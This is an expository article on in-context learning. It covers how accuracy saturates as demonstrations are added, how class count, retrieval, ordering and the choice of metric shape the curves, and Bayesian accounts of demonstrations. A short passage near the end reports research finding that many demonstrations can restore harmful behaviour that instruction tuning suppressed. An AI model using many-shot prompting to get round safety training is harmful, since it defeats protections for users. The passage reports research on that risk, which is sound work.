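# Why in-context learning saturates, and how the diversity and contrast of demonstrations affect it

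## How a language model learns from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to carry out a task from worked examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue. The examples do not change the model itself. Brown, Mann and colleagues named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3. Given a few examples, GPT-3 could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic. Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples.

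*In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that more examples generally help, but each additional one typically helps less. On many tasks, accuracy levels off after a few examples. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer matters when deciding whether to collect more examples, choose better ones or train the model instead.

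### A prompt with three demonstrations

A small prompt for sorting film reviews by sentiment might look like this:

```
I left halfway through and do not regret it. → negative
A warm, funny film with a perfect ending. → positive
The jokes were older than the cinema. → negative
I would happily watch it again tomorrow. →
```

The first three lines are demonstrations, each pairing an input with its answer. The last line is the query, an input whose answer the model has to supply. The shot count, or k, is the number of demonstrations, so this is a 3-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, though it may include an instruction. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some later models accept a million tokens. Some studies count shots per class instead, so a prompt with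 six positive and six negative reviews may be called either 12-shot or 6-shot.

The prompt above doesn't state the task. The model has to infer from three lines that the word after the arrow gives the reviewer's verdict, and that "positive" and "negative" are the only answers in use. A person would see this at a glance, largely because they already know what film reviews are like. A language model may also rely on what it already knows, or it may learn the link between review and label from the lines themselves. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that leaves this question open.

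### Prediction, embeddings and attention

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pre-training is the long first phase in which it acquires this ability. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, set out the objective: over a very large body of text, adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so as to maximise the sum of

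> log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and the volume can therefore be enormous. Xiao and Zhu list 0.3 trillion tokens for GPT-3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, a model from 2025. Presumably that text includes a great many film reviews, some with star ratings beside them. Whatever a model has learned in pre-training that bears on a task, before it meets any demonstration, is its task knowledge.

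The model represents text as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, and training tends to give similar vectors to texts that people use in similar ways. The model first looks up a learned vector for each token and adds information about the token's position. In the largest version of GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors in sequence, so that the vector for "regret" in the first line comes to reflect the words before it, including the "not" that reverses its meaning.

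Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind most current language models, around it. For the position it is updating, the model computes a score s for that position and each earlier one; later positions are off limits. It turns the scores into weights with a function known as softmax:

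> weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the vectors the model computed at the n positions.

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The first position loses two fifths of its weight although its score is unchanged. This can be harmless. If the first and fourth positions both hold the label "positive", the total weight on that label rises from 0.67 to 0.80. The loss becomes a problem when the added positions draw weight towards something the query does not need. Even then, a small weight in one attention head does not show that the model has lost the information, because each layer of a transformer has many heads that compute such averages in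 parallel, each with its own scores.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how these parts combine on short prompts similar to the one above. They studied three models with three to four billion weights each, using two classes of sentence and up to twelve demonstrations, often with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" as labels. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the vector at the label that follows it, so that vector holds both the label and the class. At the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels where the two match.

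When Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept the label, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one fell by a factor of roughly 18 on average. Using a different sentence of the same class and length changed the odds by only about 8 percent. On these prompts, a demonstration's class therefore mattered far more than its wording. Gao and Gao did not test longer tasks or problems with many classes, which may work differently.

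### The formal definition, and how fine-tuning differs

The usual definition, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, state in a slightly more general form, needs little notation. Let D be a pool of inputs with known labels, and Y the set of labels allowed. Choose k pairs from D, place them in the prompt in some order, and add the query x. The prediction is

> ŷ = the label y in Y with the highest P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

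In the film example, the model might give "positive" a probability of 0.58 and "negative" 0.07, with the rest spread over words such as "great" that are not labels. The prediction is the most probable label in Y, which here is "positive". The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The experimenter controls how many pairs to include, which ones, and their order, which Luo and colleagues report can make a large difference on some tasks.

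Fine-tuning uses the same labelled pairs to change the model's weights. The procedure repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the correct labels, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Brown and colleagues say this typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. A fine-tuned model needs no demonstrations afterwards, whereas in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the prompt is gone. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation at the start but little per query, while a long prompt adds computation to every query, even if the model stores its work on the demonstrations for reuse.

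### Choosing demonstrations for each query

Early users of in-context learning wrote or sampled one set of demonstrations and kept it for every query, but results depended heavily on which demonstrations they chose. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on a standard set of film-review sentences with five random selections of demonstrations. Four selections gave accuracies between 93.9 and 95.8 percent, and the fifth gave 86.9 percent. On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46 percent correctly when given the ten stored examples closest to each question, and 31 percent when given the ten farthest away. A fixed set cannot be close to every query, especially when the queries vary widely, so Liu and colleagues proposed choosing a new set for each one.

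This is similarity retrieval. A separate model, the encoder, turns every stored input into a single embedding. It does the same for the query when it arrives, and the k stored examples with the closest embeddings go into the prompt. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the query is (3, 4) and two stored reviews are (4, 3) and (5, 0), all with length 5. The first review scores (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96 and the second scores (3×5 + 4×0) / 25 = 0.60, so retrieval picks the first. A third review at (8, 6) would also score 0.96, because it points in the same direction as (4, 3) and the score doesn't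 depend on length. Scores range from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

Examples that are close in this sense can still have different labels. Two reviews of one film may share most of their vocabulary and reach opposite verdicts. In one test, Liu and colleagues predicted the sentiment of a film review by taking the majority label among its nearest neighbours, which they found with a general-purpose encoder. This method scored 50.2 percent, no better than chance. GPT-3 scored 92.0 percent with demonstrations retrieved by the same encoder, against an average of 88.0 percent with random ones. The neighbours helped GPT-3 even though their labels alone did not predict the answer.

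### What a flat curve can mean

Accuracy usually rises with the number of demonstrations until it reaches saturation, the point beyond which more demonstrations no longer raise it meaningfully. This point can come early or late. In the document-ranking experiments of *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026), one demonstration brought essentially all of the gain, whereas in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), translation quality began to level off only after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations.

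The word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement, and test sets are often small. Bertsch and colleagues, for example, scored each task on 250 test items, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at 90 percent accuracy. Using the same items at every shot count makes comparisons more precise, but a one-point gain can still go undetected.

Even a truly flat curve can have more than one explanation. The model may have solved the task, or come as close as errors in the test labels allow, in which case no demonstration could improve its measured accuracy. Accuracy is around 95 percent on the film-review sentences that Liu and colleagues used, which leaves little room for improvement.

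The additional demonstrations may instead carry no new information. Coverage measures this as the share of the query's features that appear in at least one demonstration. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure of this kind that runs from 0 to 1, and once it reaches 1, no further example can raise it. In *Beyond Plain Demos* (2025), Su, Yin and colleagues try to detect Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of people describing a picture. Everyone describes the same scene, so the transcripts are nearly alike whether or not the speaker is ill. Su and colleagues attribute the early saturation they see partly to that lack of variety.

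The model may also fail to use information that is in the prompt. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, longer prompts covered more of the vocabulary, which should help translation, but quality stopped improving. The paper suggests only as a plausible cause that attention had become too thinly spread.

The shape of the curve isn't enough to determine why accuracy has levelled off. A plateau well below the best known accuracy rules out a solved task, but the demonstrations may lack information the model needs, or the model may not be using information they contain. To distinguish between these, an experimenter has to vary something besides k, the number of demonstrations. One option is to hold k fixed and swap in demonstrations of a different kind. Another is to fine-tune the model on the same examples. If accuracy then rises well above the plateau, the examples probably contained something the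 model had not learned from its prompt. Measures other than accuracy can also help. When Bertsch and colleagues gave two of the strongest models of 2024 up to 3,000 demonstrations of a task with 151 possible labels, accuracy levelled off early, but the models continued to produce fewer invalid labels, so the later demonstrations were still having an effect that couldn't be seen from accuracy alone.

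Researchers have proposed three explanations for why performance can plateau before reaching its maximum. The demonstrations may only identify a task that the model already knows from pre-training, and a few demonstrations are enough for that. They may repeat one another, so that each new one adds little. Or the model may be unable to use all the demonstrations in its prompt, even when each one contains new information.

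## Where accuracy stops rising as demonstrations are added

Bertsch and colleagues define the saturation point as the smallest tested number of demonstrations at which a model reaches 95 percent of its own best score. Their 2025 conference paper mostly uses models with about seven billion weights, which was small even then. They drew demonstrations at random, averaged results over ten random selections, and allowed only valid labels as answers.

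The table below gives their results for a version of Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B with a context window (the longest prompt a model accepts) of 80,000 tokens. The largest prompts held about 2,000 demonstrations. The last column is the saturation point divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Classes | Saturation point | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | questions, by broad type of answer | 6 | 75 | 13 |
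| TREC-fine | the same questions, by detailed type | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| NLU | requests to a digital assistant | 68 | 500 | 7 |
| Banking77 | questions from bank customers | 77 | 750 | 10 |
| Clinic-150 | requests in ten different domains | 151 | 1,000 | 7 |

The saturation point varies by a factor of 13 across these datasets, but the number of demonstrations per class at that point varies only by a factor of about two. These figures are rough because Bertsch and colleagues tested widely spaced shot counts (500, 750 and 1,000, for example). Even so, a statement such as "accuracy levels off after 100 demonstrations" means little without the number of classes.

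### Why more classes need more demonstrations

Part of the reason is that a random selection has to be larger before it includes the query's own class. If all 151 classes of Clinic-150 were equally common, k random demonstrations would miss the query's class with probability

> (150/151)ᵏ

If k demonstrations are drawn at random from 150 equally common classes, as in Clinic-150, the chance that none comes from the right class is 51 percent for k = 100 and about 0.1 percent for k = 1,000. With six equally common classes, the chance is only 3 percent for k = 20. On Clinic-150, the chance of missing the right class is already below 4 percent at k = 500, yet the model needed about 1,000 demonstrations to come within 5 percent of its best score, so one demonstration per class was evidently not enough.

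Datasets with more classes may also be harder in other ways. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, Bertsch and colleagues randomly removed half the labels from each dataset, along with their examples, and averaged the results over three such subsets. The saturation point of the long-window Llama-2 fell from 50 to 23 percent of the context window on Clinic-150, and from 43 to 29 percent on Banking77. But it rose from 25 to 32 percent on TREC-fine, and Mistral-7B's saturation point almost doubled on NLU. The number of classes therefore matters most when there are many, and it doesn't fully determine where accuracy levels off.

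More recently, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) varied the number of classes within one subject. In *Seeing the Unseen*, they tested small open models on texts from Twitter and search engines that advertise drugs, gambling, forged documents and the like. Three models with seven to eight billion weights (Mistral, Llama and Qwen) improved up to 32 demonstrations and then levelled off when they only had to separate illicit texts from harmless ones. When the task was to choose among twelve illicit categories and a harmless one, no model had clearly levelled off at 128 demonstrations, the most they tried.

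The binary curves went flat at 32 demonstrations, which is 16 per class. The 13-class experiment stopped at 128 demonstrations, which is fewer than 10 per class, so it doesn't show whether accuracy on that task would keep rising or level off a little later.

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on Banking77 plateaued at about 50 to 70 demonstrations per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. This is five to seven times the saturation point in the table above for the same dataset and a model of similar size.

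Much of that gap could come from how each team reads the curve. Upasani and colleagues looked for where it flattens. With demonstrations drawn at random from the whole dataset, their model scored 82.3 percent with the largest set. The 95 percent rule would put the threshold at 78.2 percent, which the model may have passed much earlier. The teams also used different models and prompts, and the older Llama-2 scored higher (88.1 percent), so it would be wrong to join the two curves into one.

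### Random demonstrations, retrieved ones and fine-tuning

The curves so far come mostly from random demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues also retrieved a separate set for each query with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. On Banking77, retrieval raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration in the prompt and by only 4.9 points with 1,500. With the longest prompts, random demonstrations gave accuracy at most five points lower than retrieved ones on any of the datasets.

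Accuracy starts much higher and flattens sooner when demonstrations are retrieved rather than chosen at random, so a plateau with random demonstrations is not necessarily the limit of the task. With retrieved demonstrations, the original Llama-2-7B reached 93.2 percent on Banking77, even though it has room for only about 100 of them. The long-window version reached 88.1 percent with 1,750 random demonstrations. However, retrieval requires someone to label the whole pool it searches, which for Banking77 holds about 10,000 examples.

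Bertsch and colleagues suspect that long prompts help for much the same reason as retrieval, because a prompt with more demonstrations is more likely to contain one that closely matches the query. To test this, they let the query attend to every demonstration but restricted each demonstration to attending to the opening of the prompt and to others in its block. With blocks of 50 demonstrations, accuracy on Banking77 stayed at about 95 percent of its level with full attention. Combining information from distant demonstrations before the query therefore seems to add little accuracy.

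Nearby demonstrations mattered, and so did the mix of labels among them. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped the Clinic-150 demonstrations by label, accuracy fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations. The same grouping made very little difference in short prompts. An experimenter whose data is stored in label order could therefore find a plateau, or even a decline, that shuffling would remove.

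Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, both by training all its weights and by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With few examples, prompting generally did better than LoRA. On most datasets, the highest accuracy came from training all the weights on far more examples than a prompt could hold. Clinic-150 was an exception, where neither fine-tuning method beat prompting with the same number of examples. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because Bertsch and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy from each training run.

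These results show that more labelled data could still improve the model on most tasks. But the best fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples that were not in the prompt, so the results do not establish that the model failed to use information it was given.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Mistral-7B on the binary task. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are illicit with the share of illicit texts that the model flags. The model scored 0.939 with 128 retrieved demonstrations and 0.943 with 200, while LoRA on 4,480 examples gave 0.952 at best. The plateau was close to what a much larger training set could achieve, which left little room for improvement. On the 13-class task, 64 demonstrations beat LoRA on 5,200 examples. Wu and colleagues say their method needs 22 times fewer labelled examples than fine-tuning,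 but they count only the demonstrations in the prompt, not the rest of the labelled pool.

### Levelling, rising and falling

Curves from different studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in many ways. Upasani and colleagues tested one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on a range of tasks at the same four shot counts. The model is much larger than the others in the 2026 studies discussed here, most of which have three to nine billion weights, but it is still well behind the best systems of 2026. The table shows six of the tasks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, which uses F1, and translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Both F1 and BLEU run from 0 to 100 here.

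| Task | 0 shots | 4 | 16 | 32 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 | levels early |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 | levels early |
| German-to-English translation | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | levels early |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 | still rising |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 | still rising |
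| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 | falls after 4 |

Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 39 to 94 percent with four demonstrations. So few can hardly have taught the model that much science, so they probably showed it how to give its answers. Once it had learned that, more demonstrations didn't help. The two tasks on which accuracy was still rising at 32 shots require the model to find particular details in a text, and Upasani and colleagues suggest that each new demonstration there shows further patterns. The three-point fall on GPQA could easily be chance, because the test has only a few hundred questions.

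A single demonstration can produce a large gain. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, small models rank documents by relevance to a query. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. One demonstration raised the average score over three datasets from 0.398 to 0.470 for a model with four billion weights, and from 0.429 to 0.479 for one with eight billion. The main comparison includes only zero and one demonstration, so it is better evidence of the size of that first gain than of the levelling that follows.

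The shape of the curve can also depend on the model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models, with three to nine billion weights, on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). It used up to 15 demonstrations and the same prompt format for all the models on each dataset. On SciTail, a dataset of science statements, three models' performance barely changed as demonstrations were added, while Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B improved.

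The two models that improved had started with the lowest scores. Phi-4-mini's F1 on SciTail rose from 0.41 without demonstrations to 0.75 at best, while Mistral-7B's started at 0.73 and stayed there. On the QNLI dataset, Llama-3.1-8B did best with one demonstration labelled "entailment" and got worse as Dikaios and colleagues added more.

Declines also appear in much longer prompts. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on translation between English and two Indonesian languages, Javanese and Sundanese. Translation quality levelled off at about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, then dropped once the prompt filled half or more of the million-token window. In some settings, the Qwen model translated worse than it did with no demonstrations. Its answers also became unusually long near the limit, which suggests that it had stopped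 handling the prompt normally.

Accuracy can fall instead of leveling off, depending on how experimenters choose the demonstrations. On Banking77, Upasani and colleagues tested random demonstrations and, separately, the examples from each class that were most similar to the query. Using the similar examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.4 percent at one demonstration per class and 67.4 percent at 70. With 70 random demonstrations per class, it scored 82.3 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell at the largest number of demonstrations even when they were random.

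Bertsch and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant decline in accuracy on any of their datasets, partly because they excluded tasks on which accuracy fell between 1 and 10 demonstrations. One such task was TacRED, which asks how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. Their results therefore describe tasks where a few demonstrations already help, and are weaker evidence of how often demonstrations lower accuracy.

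### How the choice of metric changes the curve

A model can stop improving on one measure while still improving on another. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked five models, with 9 to 30 billion weights, to judge how difficult each text was by assigning it to a school grade, a level for language learners or an age group. The prompt contained zero to three examples per class, and the test texts came from three English collections and one Slovenian one.

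One measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the texts by difficulty in the same order as the human labels. Averaged over models, prompting methods and collections, it rose from 0.603 without examples to 0.646 with one per class, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. But the share of texts that the models assigned to exactly the right level rose with every added example on all four collections.

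Both results can be true because rank correlation measures whether the texts are in the right order, while F1 counts only exact matches. A teacher who places every text two grades too high gets the order right and every grade wrong. Examples with known grades can correct that mistake without changing the order. Qwen3.5-9B, when it answered without reasoning first, came close to this case on Newsela, a set of news articles rewritten for different school grades. Going from no examples to three per class barely changed its rank correlation, from 0.679 to 0.681, but raised its F1 from 0.033 to 0.185. That F1 is still poor, but a plot of rank correlation alone would not have shown the improvement.

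The drop of 0.012 in average rank correlation after the first example is weak evidence of a real decline. When Thieffry and Martinc ran one configuration twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and context lengths, its correlation changed by 0.122. Averages over many configurations should vary less, but 0.012 is still a small difference.

In translation, the point where scores peak also depends on the measure. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* uses ChrF++, which counts short sequences of characters and words shared with a human translation, and COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate the result. When the Nemotron model translated English into Sundanese with pairs of sentences in those languages as demonstrations, its ChrF++ score peaked at about 32,000 tokens of demonstrations and its COMET score at 512 tokens. Both curves are fairly flat, so small differences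 in score can move the peak a long way, but choosing a prompt length by ChrF++ would still give a very different result from choosing by COMET.

The accuracy curve also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. In their main experiments, Bertsch and colleagues only let the models give labels from a permitted set. When they lifted this restriction for the Llama-2 models, accuracy was lower, especially on datasets with many labels, and accuracy on Banking77 appeared to level off slightly earlier. Without the restriction, an early rise in accuracy can partly come from the model learning which labels are permitted, as happened with the two larger models they tested on Clinic-150.

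### How the largest prompt changes the conclusion

The conclusion of an experiment can depend on the largest number of demonstrations it tests. In the study by Dikaios and colleagues, Phi-4-mini had an F1 of 0.51 without demonstrations on MNLI, a dataset with three possible answers. With one to five demonstrations, its F1 collapsed, and with just one, it gave the same answer to almost everything. With eight, its results varied widely depending on which demonstrations were chosen. With 15, its F1 reached 0.81, about level with the best model in the study. If the experiment had stopped at five, the obvious conclusion would have been that demonstrations harm this model.

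In that study, four of the 15 combinations of model and dataset had their best result at 15 demonstrations, the largest number tested, so accuracy might have kept rising in some of them with more. Another four did best with just one demonstration. For the one-shot results, however, Dikaios and colleagues tried a demonstration of each label and reported the most successful, which makes those results look somewhat better than a user could expect.

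The 95 percent rule has a related weakness because it measures each model against its own best score within the range tested. By this rule, the original Llama-2-7B, which has a short context window, saturates on NLU at 100 demonstrations. Its best accuracy is 76.9 percent, while the long-window version reaches 87.5 percent on the same dataset. The limit on prompt length made the original model's curve appear to level off early. The long-window version also keeps improving past its saturation point. On Clinic-150, the rule places saturation at 1,000 demonstrations, but Bertsch and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy at 2,000. The remaining 5 percent can amount to as much as four and a half points of accuracy.

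Upasani and colleagues found a plateau on Banking77 near the limit of what they could test, because 70 demonstrations per class fill the model's 128,000-token window. Accuracy with random demonstrations rose from 80.8 percent at 50 per class to 82.3 percent at 70, while reordering the demonstrations could alone shift results by two to three points. Accuracy was clearly rising more slowly by then, but they could not test more demonstrations to confirm that it had stopped.

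The translation experiments covered a wide enough range of prompt lengths to show scores both levelling off and declining, but the best length still differed between models. Measured by ChrF++, Qwen scored highest with about 131,000 or 262,000 tokens of demonstrations in 13 of 16 settings, well past the point where levelling begins, according to the paper. Nemotron scored highest with 32,000 tokens or fewer in 15 of 16 settings. A test that stopped at 32,000 tokens would have missed nearly all of Qwen's peaks.

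Adding demonstrations can also reduce performance by making prompts so long that the software cuts off part of them. In the readability experiments, average rank correlation on Newsela fell from 0.797 without examples to 0.751 with three per class. Newsela has 11 grades, so three per class means up to 33 whole articles. For a quarter of its texts, at least one prompt was so long that the software cut off part of the text to be judged. On WeeBit, whose texts are much shorter and were never cut off, the correlation rose at every step, from 0.553 to 0.642. Thieffry and Martinc did not test the two collections with equally long prompts, so some of the decline on Newsela may be due to missing text rather than to the additional examples.

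## The view that demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows

The first explanation of saturation is that a language model learns to do many tasks in pre-training, and demonstrations only show it which one the user wants. Similarly, a person who speaks French needs only one or two translated sentences to see that someone wants English translated into French, and a hundred more would not improve their French. On this view, once the model has identified the task, more demonstrations don't raise its accuracy, which is limited by how well it already knows the task.

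### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave this view a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model must infer from the opening words what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden type the document's concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is not a biography, but it shares a concept with biographies, and a model that infers the concept will continue with "Polish".

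Their proof assumes that every pre-training document has one concept, drawn at random from a fixed set. The concept determines the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, a simple generator of text in which each token depends on an unseen state and each state depends only on the one before. They also assume that the language model has learned the pre-training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the pre-training data. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

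> P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Demonstrations change the last factor. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the right concept against a rival are

> posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ

The prior odds are the odds before any demonstration. LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of demonstration i, which is its probability under the right concept divided by its probability under the rival.

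The simple product is only approximately right. Text that jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is rare in biographies, so a prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one. Much of the proof shows that these unnatural joins add only a limited error per demonstration. If an average demonstration favours the right concept over every other concept by more than that error, the other concepts' share of the prediction shrinks towards zero as demonstrations are added, and the model gives the best answer available under the right concept. Longer demonstrations carry more evidence, which comes from the inputs as well as the labels.

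### From odds to accuracy

Suppose the right task starts at odds of 1 to 99, and each demonstration is ten times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. Suppose also that the model applies the right task with a probability p that follows these odds. When it does, it answers 85 percent of queries correctly. Otherwise it guesses between two labels and is right half the time. Its expected accuracy is

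> 0.85 × p + 0.50 × (1 − p)

| Demonstrations | Odds of the right task | p | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% | 53% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% | 68% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 99 | 99% | 85% |

The evidence grows by the same factor with each demonstration, but accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. The fifth demonstration adds about 0.3 points, and all later ones together add less than 0.04.

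More informative demonstrations speed this up. If each one favoured the right task a hundredfold, p would reach 99 percent after two demonstrations instead of four. If each favoured it only twofold, it would take 14. A less familiar task takes longer, but starting from odds of 1 to 9,999 requires only two more tenfold demonstrations. In every case accuracy levels off at 85 percent, because only better knowledge of the task could raise it further and the demonstrations do not add any.

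### Tests of the Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks from scratch on GINC, about ten million tokens of artificial text that they generated from five concepts. Accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 64, and with the length of each one. Demonstrations did not help when the training text contained only one concept, so that a network never had to infer which concept it was reading. They also did not help when they came from concepts absent from the training text, as the view implies, since a model cannot select a task it has not learned.

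Another result on GINC fits the theory less well. A 16-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, predicted unseen text about equally well, but with 64 demonstrations the transformer reached 85 percent accuracy and the LSTM 96 percent. The theory assumes a model that has learned its training text perfectly, so it cannot explain why two networks with similar imperfections level off at different accuracies. Evidently, how well a network predicts text in general does not by itself determine the highest accuracy it can reach with more demonstrations.

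Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the account into a curve that researchers can fit to real data. In its simplest form it is the weighted average from the worked example. The ceiling is P₁, the probability that the right task gives to the correct answer, and the floor is P₂, the probability that the alternatives give to it. The odds after k demonstrations are

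> p / (1 − p) = prior odds × (P₁ / P₂)^(c × k)

where c measures how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration. The formula therefore has separate terms for the starting point, the speed and the ceiling. With P₁ = 0.85 and P₂ = 0.50, a c of about 4.3 reproduces the tenfold steps in the table.

Arora and colleagues compared this curve with three others that have no Bayesian basis. On small models trained on GINC-style text, all four fitted about equally well. When fitted to only the first 5 percent of each measured curve, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest best, with an average error of 0.049 relative to the mean, against 0.062 for the next best. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, all four had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models are compatible with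 the Bayesian account, but do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian. They left out the last tenth of each model's context window, where many models got worse, a decline the formula cannot produce.

They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests and refuse harmful ones. In the fitted curves, tuning mainly lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviours, and with enough demonstrations the probability of the behaviour still rose to its plateau.

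However, the likelihood ratios may not simply multiply. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that suit a persona, such as a narcissist. The probability that the model would answer further questions in character followed an S-shaped curve like the one in the worked example, but evidence accumulated more slowly than the number of demonstrations, k. In their formula, the log odds grow with k^(1−α) instead of k. If α were 0.5, 16 demonstrations would provide only four times as much evidence as one.

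Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by adding a vector to its internal activations. This moved the whole curve left or right, as a change in the prior odds should. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at vector strengths held out from the fit. But they chose tasks on which they expected the model to get close to 100 percent, so the experiment is good evidence for the shape of the curve but provides little evidence about what sets the ceiling on harder tasks.

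Other results count against a strictly Bayesian reading. The product of the demonstrations' likelihoods is the same in any order, yet grouping the Clinic-150 demonstrations by label lowered the score of Bertsch and colleagues' model by 25.7 points. On GINC, Xie and colleagues saw accuracy vary by 10 to 40 percent between orderings of the same four demonstrations. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a test based on the martingale property. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it generates further examples. Language models failed this test. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' stated beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they match an independently calculated correct answer. The models generally violated Bayes' rule. Some researchers also see a contradiction in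 prompts whose demonstrations all have the same label.

These failures do not refute the broader view, because a model could weigh evidence badly and still be choosing among tasks it already knows. To find out whether it is choosing this way, researchers have to change what the demonstrations teach.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this view by replacing every correct label in the demonstrations with one drawn at random from the permitted labels, which removed any link between input and label. They tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Performance fell by no more than about five points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models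 still did much better than with no demonstrations.

The identification view would explain why random labels did not ruin the models' performance. Film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" still suggest sentiment analysis, even if half the labels are wrong, and the model can then use what it already knows about sentiment. If the models had been learning the task from the demonstrations, their performance should have collapsed.

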